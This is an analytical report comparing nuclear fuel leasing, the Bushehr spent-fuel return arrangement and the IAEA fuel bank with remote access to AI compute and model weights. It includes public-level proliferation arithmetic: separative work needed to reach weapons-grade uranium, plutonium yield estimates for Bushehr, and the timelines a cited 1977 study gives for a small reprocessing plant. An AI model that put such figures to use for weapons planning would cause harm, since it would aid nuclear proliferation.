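# Nuclear fuel leasing, spent-fuel return and fuel banks as models for remote access to AI compute

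## Supplying a service while withholding the means to produce it

A country can run nuclear power stations without owning the plants that make their fuel. When Rauf (2015) reviewed the industry for the Arms Control Association, thirty countries generated nuclear power and fewer than half of them enriched uranium on any scale. The others bought the service abroad. Supplier governments have reason to prefer this, because the machines that make reactor fuel can also make material for bombs. Since the 1950s they have devised several arrangements to make buying fuel more attractive than building the plants to produce it. Under fuel leasing, a supplier delivers fuel on condition that the used fuel goes back to it or to an agreed third party. Russia supplies Iran's Bushehr reactor on these terms. A fuel bank is a reserve for states whose normal supply has failed.

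States that want AI face a comparable choice. Advanced models are trained and run on large numbers of specialized processors called AI chips. A state can buy these chips, or it can use them over a network while a company elsewhere owns and runs them, which is called remote compute access. The company keeps the hardware, so it can stop the service. Whether the nuclear arrangements can serve as models for remote access depends first on which parts of the two industries correspond.

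### From ore to spent fuel

Mills turn uranium ore into yellowcake, a concentrated powder. About 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in most reactors, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. A conversion plant turns the yellowcake into uranium hexafluoride, which becomes a gas when heated. An enrichment plant then passes the gas through long chains of centrifuges, each of which slightly raises the share of the lighter uranium-235 molecules. The product is low-enriched uranium (LEU), defined as uranium with less than 20 per cent uranium-235. Power reactors generally need 2 to 4 per cent, according to Rauf. A fabrication plant presses the enriched uranium into pellets and seals them in metal rods.

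Enrichment is the first of the two steps that can yield bomb material, because centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also enrich uranium to weapons grade. Most of the work comes in the early stages. Enrichment companies sell their service in units of separative work, which are calculated by giving each stream of uranium a value V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x)), where x is its share of uranium-235. The work done is the mass of the product times its value, plus the same quantity for the waste, minus the same quantity for the feed. If the waste keeps 0.3 per cent uranium-235, producing a kilogram at 90 per cent, a typical level for weapons, takes about 193 units of work starting from natural uranium. The same kilogram can be made from about 24 kilograms of uranium at 4 per cent, which takes about 128 of those units to produce, so a state with centrifuges and enough LEU at reactor grade starts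 with about two-thirds of the work done.

Inside the reactor, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and becomes plutonium. The fuel is intensely radioactive when operators remove it after several years, and the plutonium, around 1 per cent of the material, cannot be used in a weapon while it is mixed with the rest. Reprocessing is the second sensitive step, in which a plant dissolves the spent fuel and chemically separates out the uranium and the plutonium, which can then be used in new fuel or a bomb.

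A state that buys its fuel, burns it and sends the spent fuel away neither enriches uranium nor reprocesses spent fuel. Buying fuel is already ordinary commerce. *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), a study by experts whom the International Atomic Energy Agency convened, cites a power plant in Finland that within two years bought uranium from mines in seven countries, used conversion plants in three and bought enrichment from three companies. At the time, however, governments owned essentially all reprocessing plants, and there was no international market for disposing of spent fuel.

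### From chip factory to answers

The compute supply chain has fewer steps than the nuclear one and, at some of them, far fewer suppliers. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that chip factories use to print circuits onto silicon. According to *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates 90 per cent of advanced AI chips. By comparison, each dual-use good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*).

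The finished chips go into data centres, where operators wire thousands of them together. Some operators use the machines for their own work, and many rent out time on them. A customer sends data and a program, and the chips carry out the computation. During training, the chips adjust the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, until the model performs well on the data. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, according to the figure used in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). Running the trained model to produce answers also requires chips, though each copy needs much less computing power than training did.

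A foreign customer can therefore buy two kinds of access. With remote compute access, the customer rents the machines, chooses what to run on them and can download the resulting files, including model weights. With hosted model access, the customer sends questions to a model that someone else has trained and receives only the answers.

### Three versions of the nuclear bargain

The nuclear offer began as a plan to share material. *Atoms for Peace* (Eisenhower, 1953), a speech to the UN General Assembly, proposed that the governments "principally involved", including the Soviet Union, contribute uranium and fissionable material from their stockpiles to a new international agency. The agency would guard this "bank of fissionable material" and allocate it for use in agriculture, medicine and, above all, electricity generation in regions short of power. Eisenhower asked no state to give up enrichment.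 The plan would instead begin to shrink the nuclear powers' stockpiles, and he argued that work could start before countries agreed on a worldwide system of inspection. He also expected the knowledge of how to make bombs to reach other countries in time, "possibly all others".

Fifteen years later, the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT) attached conditions. Under Article II, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them. Under Article III, they accept safeguards, meaning accounting and inspection by the IAEA to detect diversion of nuclear material. Article III also forbids all parties to supply these states with nuclear material, or equipment for producing it, unless safeguards cover the material. In return, Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and commits the parties to the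 "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information.

Article IV of the NPT mentions neither enrichment nor reprocessing. Customer states can read "production" as including making fuel, provided they do so peacefully and under inspection. Suppliers can answer that a right to nuclear energy is not a right to any particular machine. The dispute was still unresolved in April 2026, when *Will the 2026 NPT Rev Con Resolve the 'Inalienable Right to Nuclear Energy' Dilemma?* (Pandey, 2026) discussed it ahead of that year's review conference. The dispute matters for any offer of fuel in place of fuel-making plants, because a customer who believes it already has the right to a plant will see the offer as a request to give up that right.

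The 2005 expert study INFCIRC/640 came closest to making that request openly. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, commissioned a group with members from 26 countries in June 2004 to produce it. When the IAEA announced the results, it recalled his suggestion that the spread of enrichment and reprocessing could be the "Achilles' heel" of the non-proliferation regime. The group judged every arrangement by whether it lowered the risk of proliferation and whether it assured customers of supply. It noted that schemes had seldom fully met either test, and that meeting both had proved harder still.

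The mildest options the IAEA group considered would strengthen supply guarantees without changing who owned the plants. Enrichment companies could guarantee capacity to a state that had agreed not to have its own plant and was then refused service by its supplier. A consortium of governments could give the same guarantee, acting as what the group called a kind of "intergovernmental fuel bank". The IAEA itself could also guarantee supply to states in good standing. The group expected that these states would have to renounce enrichment and reprocessing and accept the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. It noted that company guarantees would avoid spreading know-how, but that keeping spare capacity idle would be expensive. The group also listed fuel leasing combined with take-back as an option.

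More ambitious options involved shared ownership, and two European companies were already examples. Urenco was a joint British, Dutch and German venture under a governmental committee. Eurodif enriched uranium only in France and sent the product to the foreign partners who had helped pay for the plant. The partners had a financial stake and a supply of fuel but no enrichment equipment at home, which makes Eurodif the closer analogue to a foreign-owned share in a data centre.

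These three versions differ in what they require of states. Eisenhower asked the nuclear powers for material. Under the NPT, other states renounce weapons and accept inspection, but may have their own fuel plants. Only the supply guarantees in INFCIRC/640 offer a service to states that forgo the means to produce it, and governments soon dropped that condition. When the IAEA's board approved a fuel reserve in 2010, Rauf records, it stressed that the reserve would not limit any state's choices about its own fuel cycle.

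### What a chip corresponds to

In an appendix to their study, Sastry and colleagues compare uranium with computing power in two ways. Their diagram lines up the two production chains. Ore becomes yellowcake, which is enriched into low- or highly enriched uranium. Similarly, raw materials become chips, which training turns into a model below or above some level of capability. This comparison treats chips as the material being processed. Sastry and colleagues correct this in a footnote. Chips are where data is processed, so a single chip is more like a centrifuge and a data centre more like an enrichment plant.

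| Uranium | Diagram in Sastry and colleagues | Their footnote |
|---|---|---|
| Yellowcake, the feed | AI chips | Data |
| Centrifuge | No counterpart | AI chip |
| Enrichment plant | Training | Data centre |
| Enriched uranium | Trained model | Trained model (implied) |

The footnote is the better guide, and it has a consequence for rental that the paper does not mention. Selling chips resembles selling centrifuges, so renting compute resembles buying enrichment services. Enrichment companies commonly work on uranium that the customer has bought elsewhere. The Finnish power plant got its uranium from one set of suppliers and its enrichment from another, and it took delivery of the enriched uranium while the centrifuges stayed where they were. Similarly, a customer who rents compute for training brings data and a program, pays for the use of the machines and leaves with a trained model.

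The analogy weakens because a cloud company has less control over the process than an enrichment company does. An enrichment contract fixes the level of uranium-235, and the company runs the centrifuges, so it knows what it is delivering. A cloud company supplies electricity, cooling and working chips, but the renter decides what the chips compute. Without extra measures, the company may be unable to tell whether the job is a weather forecast or the training of an advanced model. A reactor also uses up its fuel, whereas anyone holding a model's weights can copy them.

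Hosted model access resembles a different nuclear arrangement, in which a country imports electricity from a reactor across the border. Sastry and colleagues do not name this counterpart either. The customer receives only the output, not the trained model or the machines. The comparison works because a data centre can both train a model, as a plant enriches uranium, and run it, as a reactor burns fuel, whereas the nuclear industry keeps these two jobs separate.

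A looser comparison treats compute itself as the fuel. O'Keefe leans this way in likening control over chips and data centres to the regulation of highly enriched uranium, while conceding that chips have a much wider range of harmless uses. The comparison partly holds, because a customer state pays for machine time, uses it up and needs more, and a supplier that stops delivering causes real trouble. That trouble arrives sooner with compute, since a reactor can keep running for months on the fuel already inside it. The comparison fails on what has to be returned. Spent fuel is the dangerous remainder of a fuel delivery, so leasing contracts concentrate on its return. Rented chips never leave the supplier. If anything dangerous remains with the customer, it is the model, which is easy to overlook if compute is thought of as fuel.

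Sastry and colleagues give their own reasons for caution. Chips emit no radiation, so border guards cannot detect them as they might detect uranium, and inspectors cannot use the measurements that nuclear accounting relies on. They worry more about leaked model weights. Published information about bomb design has often not been enough to build a bomb, whereas a person with moderate skill who obtains a model's weights can skip the expensive training. They consider the nuclear regime only partly successful, and they note that it grew over decades, largely in response to crises.

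### Trading AI access for restraint

Cullen O'Keefe, research director at the Institute for Law and AI, has proposed an exchange of this general kind for AI. The United States and its allies would use their hold on the chip supply chain to build an agreement. Members would regulate the most capable AI systems on their territory, share the benefits with states that would otherwise miss out, and keep high-risk systems away from non-members, if necessary through export controls on chips and on large amounts of cloud computing. In an interview published as *Cullen O'Keefe on "Chips for Peace"* (Frazier, O'Keefe and Patja, 2024), he called the plan an adaptation of the Atoms for Peace deal.

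The benefits include subsidised access to models, computing capacity reserved for running them, help with building domestic capacity, and cash. O'Keefe also suggested in the interview that suppliers could build data centres for running models inside the recipient countries, since these can be smaller than the ones used for training. But the essay warns that a recipient might leave the agreement and keep the compute and weights it had received. Access to models hosted abroad would largely avoid this problem, because the recipient would hold neither. O'Keefe does not rank the benefits by this risk. He says that recipient states should have the leading voice in choosing among them, and some will presumably want the data centres.

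In a paper written in September 2024 and published in July 2025, Belfield proposed a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the NPT. An international AI agency would set safety standards and check compliance. Participating states would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that met the standards, just as Article III of the NPT makes safeguards a condition of nuclear supply. Belfield expects the leverage to last because chips go out of date within a few years, so stockpiling them is a poor defence against a cut-off. He concedes that the scheme would attract an old complaint about the NPT, that it allows some states what it denies to others. He names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as buyers who could resent the conditions.

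A compliant state earns hardware under this agreement. If a chip corresponds to a centrifuge, Belfield's proposal supplies centrifuges to states that accept inspection, which is faithful to the NPT but nearly the reverse of the offer in INFCIRC/640. The members in O'Keefe's proposal do not promise to do without chips either. Both proposals offer access in return for good conduct, and neither would have a customer state accept a service in place of the chips.

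Belfield comes closer to the fuel-supply model in a separate proposal for a joint AI project of the United States and its allies. The project would train a model at one secure site. Users in member countries would then either query it remotely or use it through licensed organisations that had received the weights. Belfield compares the second arrangement to a central enrichment plant that ships LEU to power stations. Inspectors would check whether licence holders had copied the weights or added dangerous abilities through further training. A footnote mentions Eisenhower's proposal for a bank of fissionable material, but misdates the speech to September 1954.

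O'Keefe recognizes the danger that a departing member keeps its share, and Belfield would have inspectors watch for copied weights, but neither discusses fuel leasing, the return of spent fuel or the IAEA's fuel bank. They also don't propose a reserve of compute for a state whose supplier has cut it off for political reasons, which is the situation the guarantees in INFCIRC/640 were designed for.

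## Reactor fuel with spent-fuel return: Russia and Iran's Bushehr plant

Russia's arrangement for the Bushehr reactor, on Iran's Gulf coast, is the full form of fuel leasing, in which Russia makes the fuel, Iran uses it, and Russia takes it back. The first two steps have happened, years behind schedule. No return shipment is on record, and in March 2026, nearly fifteen years after the reactor started, about 210 tonnes of spent fuel were still at the plant.

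### Negotiating the return

A West German company, Kraftwerk Union, started building two reactors at Bushehr in 1975. It left after the 1979 revolution, when the new government stopped paying, and Iraqi aircraft bombed the unfinished buildings in the 1980s. In 1995, Russia contracted to fit a Russian reactor, a VVER-1000 with an output of about 1,000 megawatts, into the German structure and to supply its fuel for the first ten years. Gorchakov (2026), who covers the nuclear industry for the environmental organisation Bellona, says that Russia also committed to take back the spent fuel for reprocessing.

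For years Russia had no final agreement with Iran to import the spent fuel, although it had told the United States it would do so (Kucia, *Russia, Iran Finalize Spent Fuel Agreement*). In December 2002 the Russian atomic energy minister, Alexander Rumyantsev, went to Iran and settled a text that covered ten years' worth of spent fuel. He hoped to sign it within a month, but the two countries did not sign it for more than two years.

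According to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Iran*, Iran was reluctant to return the used fuel unless Russia paid for it. Spent fuel contains uranium and plutonium that have some value as new fuel, so an owner can argue for payment, but it is also expensive to store, so the recipient can reply that it is taking on a burden. Russia had leverage because it had not yet delivered any fuel. It refused to ship fresh fuel until Iran accepted the return terms, and the power station was of little use to Iran without it.

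On 27 February 2005, Rumyantsev announced that Russia and Iran had signed agreements on supplying the fuel and returning it. Arms Control Today's *Iran, Russia Reach Nuclear Agreement* described the planned sequence. Fuel would arrive about six months before the reactor started, which Russia then expected to happen in late 2006. Spent fuel would first cool in a pond at the plant, because newly used fuel is too hot and too radioactive to transport, and then go to a storage site at Zheleznogorsk in Siberia. Nobody had settled how long the cooling would last. One Russian government expert assumed two years and put the first return in 2011 at the earliest, while other Russian officials had told the Americans it would take three to five years.

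### Why the United States dropped its opposition

The US government originally wanted Russia to abandon Bushehr. It argued that the project would give Iran expertise and equipment useful for a weapons programme, and it worried about the plutonium the reactor would produce. In June 2003 John Bolton, then an under secretary of state, told a congressional committee that Iran could build "over 80 nuclear weapons" if it ran the reactor for five to six years and then left the NPT. Arms Control Today pointed out that this estimate assumed a reprocessing plant that Iran was not known to have.

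President Bush had already raised the reactor with President Putin in May 2002, and two months later US officials said that Washington would stop objecting in public if Russia took steps to reduce the risk. One such step was requiring Iran to return the spent fuel. This addressed the objection about plutonium, since Iran cannot reprocess fuel it no longer has, but not the objection about expertise and equipment.

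The 2005 agreement also let US officials argue that Iran did not need its own enrichment programme, because Russia would supply the fuel. Bush made this argument when the first shipment arrived in 2007, and a State Department spokesman repeated it in 2010, but Iran went on enriching uranium. According to Crail's *Bushehr Fuel Loading Commences*, US officials had by 2010 spent five years presenting Bushehr as a model for Iran's nuclear programme.

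In February 2005 a senior US official said Russia had "made it clear" that it would not complete the reactor until Iran had met its international obligations. This was optimistic, because Iran was then under no legal obligation to suspend enrichment and Putin was saying publicly that Iran did not intend to make nuclear weapons. The US government also had second thoughts. In March 2010 Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, asked Moscow to delay construction as a signal to Iran, Nuclear Engineering International reported, but Russian officials declined.

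### Deliveries, delays and seals

The schedule slipped almost immediately, and in September 2006 the two countries agreed on new dates. Kerr's *Russia, Iran Sign Deal to Fuel Bushehr Reactor* lists these as March 2007 for the fuel and September 2007 for the start of operations. Russia missed both. Russian officials cited technical problems and later overdue payments by Iran, while Iranian officials complained first of an incompetent contractor and then of Western pressure on Moscow. US and European officials told Kerr's magazine they believed Russia was slowing the work to pressure Iran, but the head of the Russian nuclear agency denied that the reactor was linked to other disputes.

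Several of these explanations may have been true at once, and that uncertainty is a problem for a customer state. A supplier that can cite an unpaid bill whenever it wants to apply pressure gives a weak assurance of supply, and outsiders will find it hard to prove that politics caused the delay.

The first fuel arrived on 16 December 2007. According to World Nuclear News' *Russia delivers nuclear fuel to Iranian reactor*, the full order was 163 fuel assemblies, the bundles of rods that make up the reactor's core, and 17 spares. IAEA inspectors checked and sealed the containers before delivery, and Iran guaranteed in writing that it would use the fuel only to generate electricity at Bushehr. All 82 tonnes had arrived by the end of January 2008. The assemblies stayed under IAEA seal until operators loaded them, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Bushehr Nuclear Power Plant (BNPP)*.

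A seal shows inspectors whether someone has opened a fuel container, though it cannot stop anyone from taking the fuel. Detecting this mattered because fresh fuel is already partly enriched, which reduces the work needed to make a uranium bomb. The Russian fuel contained uranium enriched to 3.6 per cent. If all 82 tonnes had been at that level, a chemical plant could in principle have converted the pellets back into gas, and centrifuges could then have enriched the gas to produce about three tonnes of weapons-grade uranium. The fuel spent more than two and a half years in storage in Iran before loading began in August 2010. Leased fuel therefore needs inspection both before it goes into the reactor and after it comes out.

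In February 2011, after the fuel was loaded, a pump from the 1970s failed and may have shed metal particles into the cooling water, so operators had to remove, clean and reload the fuel. The reactor started on 8 May 2011 and began supplying the grid that September. Iran formally took over the reactor two years later.

| Step | Russian expectation in early 2005 | Revised date, September 2006 | Outcome |
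|---|---|---|---|
| First fuel delivery | About mid-2006 | March 2007 | December 2007 |
| Reactor starts | Late 2006 | September 2007 | May 2011 |
| Spent fuel begins returning | 2011 at the earliest | Not mentioned | No recorded shipment |

Russia kept a further hold over Iran throughout because Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear corporation, owned the specifications for making the fuel assemblies. A Russian diplomat said in 2009 that he doubted Rosatom had handed them over. Without them, Iran could enrich uranium to the right level and still be unable to make an assembly for Bushehr. In August 2010 Iran proposed a consortium that would do part of the manufacturing in Iran under Russian licence. According to the World Nuclear Association, the two countries committed in a 2014 memorandum to work on arrangements for making fuel or its components in Iran.

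### The fuel that did not go back

On 3 March 2026, three days after the United States and Israel began a war against Iran, Rosatom's director general, Alexey Likhachev, warned reporters what a strike on Bushehr might hit. The reactor contained 72 tonnes of fuel, and there were another 210 tonnes of spent fuel, he said, according to TASS's *IN BRIEF*. The spent-fuel figure also allowed outsiders to check whether Russia had been collecting the fuel.

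Gorchakov estimates that 210 tonnes is roughly what a VVER-1000 would have used up since 2011, which suggests that the spent fuel has accumulated in Iran despite the agreement to return it. This is an inference from quantities, since he cites no shipping records. Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon official who heads the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, says outright that Russia promised to remove the fuel and "never did". NTI's history of the plant lists deliveries from Russia but no shipments back.

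The reactor's output supports them. In an April 2026 article, Sokolski cites an IAEA database showing that Bushehr had produced 7,851,750 megawatt-days of heat (a megawatt-day is the heat a one-megawatt source gives off in a day). If the 210 tonnes had produced all of it, each tonne would have yielded about 37,000 megawatt-days. Reactors of this type commonly get 40,000 to 50,000 from a tonne. The site therefore already holds somewhat more spent fuel than one would expect from the heat produced, even before subtracting the heat that came from fuel still in the core. This makes a large unnoticed shipment unlikely.

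In November 2014, Russia and Iran signed a protocol for further reactors that again provided for the return of all used fuel. In its 2015 nuclear agreement with six powers, Iran stated its intention to ship out all spent fuel and agreed not to reprocess any for 15 years.

It is less clear why the fuel stayed. Cost is one likely reason, given the earlier quarrel, and Sokolski proposes that Saudi Arabia or another Gulf state pay for regular shipments to Russia. The structure of the deal may also matter. The US government had wanted the return clause most, but it was not a party to the contract. Russia and Iran both lost little by waiting, since Russia would have to transport the fuel and then store or reprocess it, while Iran could leave it in an existing pond. Before 2007 Russia could withhold the first delivery until Iran signed, but refusing to supply later fuel because old fuel had not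 left would have lost Russia a customer. Russia may also have been partly responsible for the delay.

### Estimating the plutonium

Sokolski uses the heat figure to estimate how much plutonium the reactor has made. The method works because the neutrons that sustain the heat output also create the plutonium. He takes an average of 0.25 grams of plutonium for each megawatt-day:

7,851,750 megawatt-days × 0.25 grams = about 1,960 kilograms

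The IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium is 8 kilograms, roughly the amount at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. Dividing the total by 8 gives about 245 significant quantities. Sokolski raises the total to roughly 2,100 kilograms, because the first load of fuel was less enriched, came out sooner and produced about 0.4 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day. He then assumes 10 kilograms per weapon and gets a little over 200 bombs.

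The total is plausible, since 210 tonnes of spent fuel would also contain 2,100 kilograms of plutonium at the usual share of about 1 per cent. But the heat figure covers all the fuel the reactor has ever burned, including what is still in the core. Some of the plutonium is therefore inside an operating reactor and not in the pond, where Sokolski places almost all of it.

Returning spent fuel on time would have reduced the stock at Bushehr but not eliminated it. The plant has discharged roughly 17 tonnes of fuel a year since it entered commercial operation in 2013. If each batch had gone to Russia after three years of cooling, the pond would hold about 50 tonnes at any time. With five years of cooling, it would hold about 85 tonnes. At 1 per cent plutonium, that is between 60 and 100 significant quantities. Bolton's figure of more than 80 weapons falls within this range, so the risk he described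 in 2003 would have remained even if Russia had fully honoured the clause. Take-back limits how much dangerous material a customer holds at one time, but a trained model, unlike spent fuel, is usable as soon as the customer has downloaded it.

### Could Iran make bombs from it?

Most of the argument since April 2026 has been about whether Iran could use the plutonium, and whether anyone would notice in time.

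One objection is that the plutonium at Bushehr is poorly suited to weapons. Weapons designers prefer plutonium that is almost entirely plutonium-239. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more of its plutonium becomes plutonium-240, which emits neutrons spontaneously and can start the chain reaction too early, so that the bomb fizzles. Plutonium from normal power-reactor operation contains a good deal of plutonium-240 and is called "reactor-grade". In Fox News' *Experts warn Trump administration any Iran deal must close plutonium pathway*, the physicist and former inspector David Albright said that almost all the plutonium at Bushehr is reactor-grade. He said that a state can make a weapon from it, but that getting a large explosion is "tricky". He added that the archive of Iran's past weapons work contains no plutonium bomb design.

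Reactor-grade plutonium is thus a worse material for weapons, but few of the people involved treat it as harmless. According to Sokolski, the US Department of Energy concluded in the 1990s that all of it can be used in weapons. The IAEA applies its safeguards regardless of grade. *Reactor Grade Plutonium and Nuclear Weapons* (Jones, 2018) records that some people had suggested separate categories to save effort on the less suitable material, but that the agency's secretariat decided against this after consulting states with nuclear weapons.

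Operators could also produce plutonium better suited to weapons by shutting the reactor down early and removing the fuel, though Crail observed in 2010 that this would be conspicuous. In October 2012 operators unloaded fuel after only about two months of use, apparently because of metal fragments left over from the pump failure, according to the World Nuclear Association. It adds that Iran seems not to have kept the IAEA fully informed. Sokolski writes in RealClearDefense's *Blocking Iran's Other Option* that the fuel held some 20 bombs' worth of near-weapons-grade plutonium and that the Pentagon sent drones to make sure it stayed at the plant. The operators put fuel back into the reactor and restarted it that December. An innocent repair can thus look like the first step of a diversion, though in this case other governments were watching.

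The stronger objection is that Iran has no known reprocessing plant. Andrea Stricker of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute that takes a hard line on Iran, told Fox News that Iran would have to acquire such a plant illicitly, along with sophisticated handling equipment. Gorchakov also thinks Bushehr's fuel is highly unlikely to be used for weapons, partly for this reason. Sokolski responds by citing a 1977 US government study of a small reprocessing plant in a building about 40 metres long and 18 metres wide. According to the study, the plant would take no more than six months to build. It could separate enough plutonium for one bomb in its first ten days of operation, and enough for another every day after that. Sokolski adds that Iranian scientists mastered the chemistry on a small scale three decades ago.

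That answer does not fully support his claim that Iran would need no more time to build its first plutonium bomb than its first uranium bomb. He counts the two to three weeks only from when all the necessary facilities exist. Iran would first have to build the small plant, possibly in secret and under close foreign surveillance, and then develop a weapon design suited to the material. The estimate of 200 bombs measures the size of the stock and is little guide to how soon Iran could have even one.

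The remaining disagreement is about detection. Albright expects inspectors would notice missing fuel and Russia would then suspend deliveries, shutting down a multibillion-dollar plant. Sokolski doubts inspectors would notice soon enough. Cameras at Bushehr run for 90 days before inspectors can see the footage, and he thinks that would be long enough to remove the fuel and make a bomb. He wants cameras that send images abroad every few minutes, which the IAEA once requested and Iran refused.

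Recent events support his point about timing. Iran cut back its cooperation with the IAEA after US and Israeli attacks in June 2025. The IAEA (2026) reported that its inspections at Bushehr resumed at the end of that August, and Stricker credits Russia with insisting on them. But according to Sokolski, no inspector had returned by late April 2026, which stretched the usual three months between inspections to eight. A later IAEA report (2026) recorded that Iran had written in February that attacks and threats made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Inspectors visited Bushehr again in early June, according to ThePrint's *Iran allows Bushehr inspections but blocks checks on enriched uranium stockpile* (2026). Bushehr was still an exception. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026), which Albright heads, described a near-total loss of monitoring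 at Iranian nuclear sites.

The threat of a Russian cut-off gives Iran's government a good reason to leave the spent fuel alone if it values the electricity. But a government that had decided to build a bomb, and expected to finish within months, might accept the loss of a reactor that supplied about 1 per cent of the country's electricity in 2021.

In July, ExchangeMonitor's *Iran nuclear plant debate revives calls for tighter spent fuel safeguards* (2026) reported that the Iranian scholar Sasan Karimi considered the risk overstated and that Sokolski had replied by again calling for the fuel to be removed. Stricker, who thinks the plutonium would be hard to use, also suggested that Russia could take it away, and proposed monthly inspections. Removing the fuel appeals to people on both sides of the technical argument because it would make most of that argument unnecessary.

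### Strikes near the plant and the Russian withdrawal

The fuel Russia left behind became a different kind of danger during the war. An attack occurred a few hundred metres from the plant on the first day of the war, 28 February 2026. Iran reported that projectiles hit the grounds on 17, 24 and 27 March without damaging the reactor. On 4 April, a suspected Israeli attack reportedly killed a guard near the plant (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). A ceasefire paused the bombing three days later.

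A spent-fuel pond needs a steady supply of cooling water. Scientific American reported that damage to Bushehr's pond could release radioactive caesium into the Persian Gulf, threatening fisheries and the drinking water of millions of people. If Russia had collected the fuel after three to five years of cooling, the pond would have held a quarter to two-fifths as much spent fuel as it did.

Russia began withdrawing its people on the first day. Rosatom initially evacuated 94, mostly children and non-essential staff, and 639 Russian citizens remained on 3 March. Gorchakov counted another 313 who left in two groups that month. The Moscow Times' *Rosatom Prepares Final Staff Evacuation From Bushehr Nuclear Plant* (2026) reported on 2 April that the last large departure was close. In an October interview reported by Balakirev (2026) for the Russian broadcaster Vesti, Likhachev said about 20 people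 had stayed throughout to look after the equipment and direct the technical work.

Russian specialists returned to Bushehr slowly. On 10 August, 25 were at the site, according to World Nuclear News' *Rosatom staff begin returning to Iran's Bushehr nuclear plant* (2026), and Likhachev made a full return conditional on a final agreement between the United States and Iran to end hostilities. By mid-November, 180 were there and Rosatom planned to have 300, the Russian state broadcaster RT (2026) reported.

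Many of these people were there to build two more reactors, so their absence did not stop the existing one. In May 2012 a Russian manager said there was "not a single Iranian operator at Bushehr", but by 2026 the plant could evidently manage with very few Russians. Likhachev said the reactor kept operating during the March strikes. According to the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026), six Russian specialists had arrived by late September for planned maintenance that was about to begin.

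### Russian return terms in other countries

The 2014 protocol with Iran covered up to eight more reactors. Rosatom would supply their fuel for as long as they operated, rather than for ten years, and take back all the spent fuel for reprocessing and storage. The World Nuclear Association describes this as Rosatom's usual practice abroad, but the written commitments vary.

Russia's 2011 agreement with Belarus provides for spent fuel from the Ostrovets plant to return to Russia on terms the two governments would settle separately. Belarus plans to accept the radioactive waste that remains after reprocessing, so the plutonium would stay in Russia while some of the waste would return to Belarus. Bangladesh signed a specific agreement on returning spent fuel from its Rooppur plant in 2017. Turkey's terms are the loosest of the three. Its 2010 agreement with Russia provides only that Russian-origin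 fuel from the Akkuyu plant may go to Russia for reprocessing if the governments agree, even though a Rosatom subsidiary owns the plant.

None of these arrangements has had much time to succeed or fail. The first Belarusian reactor entered commercial operation in 2021 and the other two plants are newer, so little of their fuel could have cooled long enough to ship. Finland's older arrangement is more encouraging. Finland sent spent fuel from its Soviet-designed reactors at Loviisa to Russia for years, and stopped in 1996 because of its own law against exporting nuclear waste.

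## The IAEA fuel bank and other reserves of last resort

When Russian fuel deliveries for Bushehr were late, Iran had no other supplier. Fuel banks are meant for states that cannot buy fuel anywhere else. The best known is the IAEA's LEU Bank, which holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in eastern Kazakhstan. It opened in October 2019, and no state had drawn on it by August 2025.

### What the bank holds and who controls it

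The bank's 90 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride are stored as a waxy solid in 60 steel cylinders at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Oskemen. Jawerth's *Fully Stocked and Operational* states that this would typically make one full core for a 1,000-megawatt light-water reactor, or three reloads (partial refuellings). The IAEA equates this to powering a large city for three years.

The amount is tiny compared with the commercial market, which, according to Rauf, supplied more than 380 reloads a year in 2015. The bank could help a country with one or two reactors through a dispute, but it could do little for a country with twenty.

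The IAEA owns the uranium, and the Ulba plant looks after it. The host agreement, published in Kazakhstan's *On the ratification of the Agreement* (2016), forbids the government to search, requisition or confiscate IAEA property and exempts that property from export bans. Kazakh law otherwise applies at the site, and Kazakhstan is responsible for safety and for guarding the store. People may enter without the consent of the IAEA's Director General only for regulatory inspections, for work the operator has contracted to do, or in an emergency, and the operator must log each visit. The agency can add its own locks and seals, and its inspectors apply safeguards to the store under Kazakhstan's ordinary safeguards agreement.

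Kazakhstan pays for the storage, including heating, electricity and staff, and the IAEA pays one euro a year. The agency also pays to buy and ship the uranium. The agreement took effect on 31 January 2017 and runs for ten years, so the first term presumably ends in January 2027. It renews automatically unless one side ends it.

### Thirteen years from offer to opening

In Vienna in September 2006, former US senator Sam Nunn offered the IAEA $50 million towards a reserve. He spoke for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a private American organisation he co-chaired, and the money came from the investor Warren Buffett. NTI made the offer conditional on governments contributing another $100 million and the IAEA approving the reserve. Buffett also wanted a two-year deadline, according to NTI's *The IAEA LEU Bank*, but later agreed to three one-year extensions.

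The United States pledged about $50 million in December 2007. Norway promised $5 million, the United Arab Emirates $10 million and the European Union up to €25 million. Kuwait's pledge of $10 million took the total past the target in March 2009.

Approval was harder to get than money. The decision lay with the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors, which in June 2009 declined to go ahead with either NTI's plan or a similar one from Russia. That November, Russia asked for a vote on its own plan, although the Board traditionally decides by consensus. The plan passed by 23 votes to 8, with 3 abstentions, according to a Vienna diplomat quoted in Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Russian Fuel Bank Plan*.

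On 3 December 2010 the Board approved the IAEA's own bank by 28 votes to none, with six abstentions and one absence. The country-by-country record in Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan* shows that none of the eight opponents from 2009 voted in favour. Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and Venezuela abstained, Pakistan was absent, and Cuba, Egypt and Malaysia had left the Board. India, which had abstained in 2009, voted yes and explained that it hoped to take part as a supplier. It could not have been a customer, because it does not accept safeguards on all its nuclear facilities.

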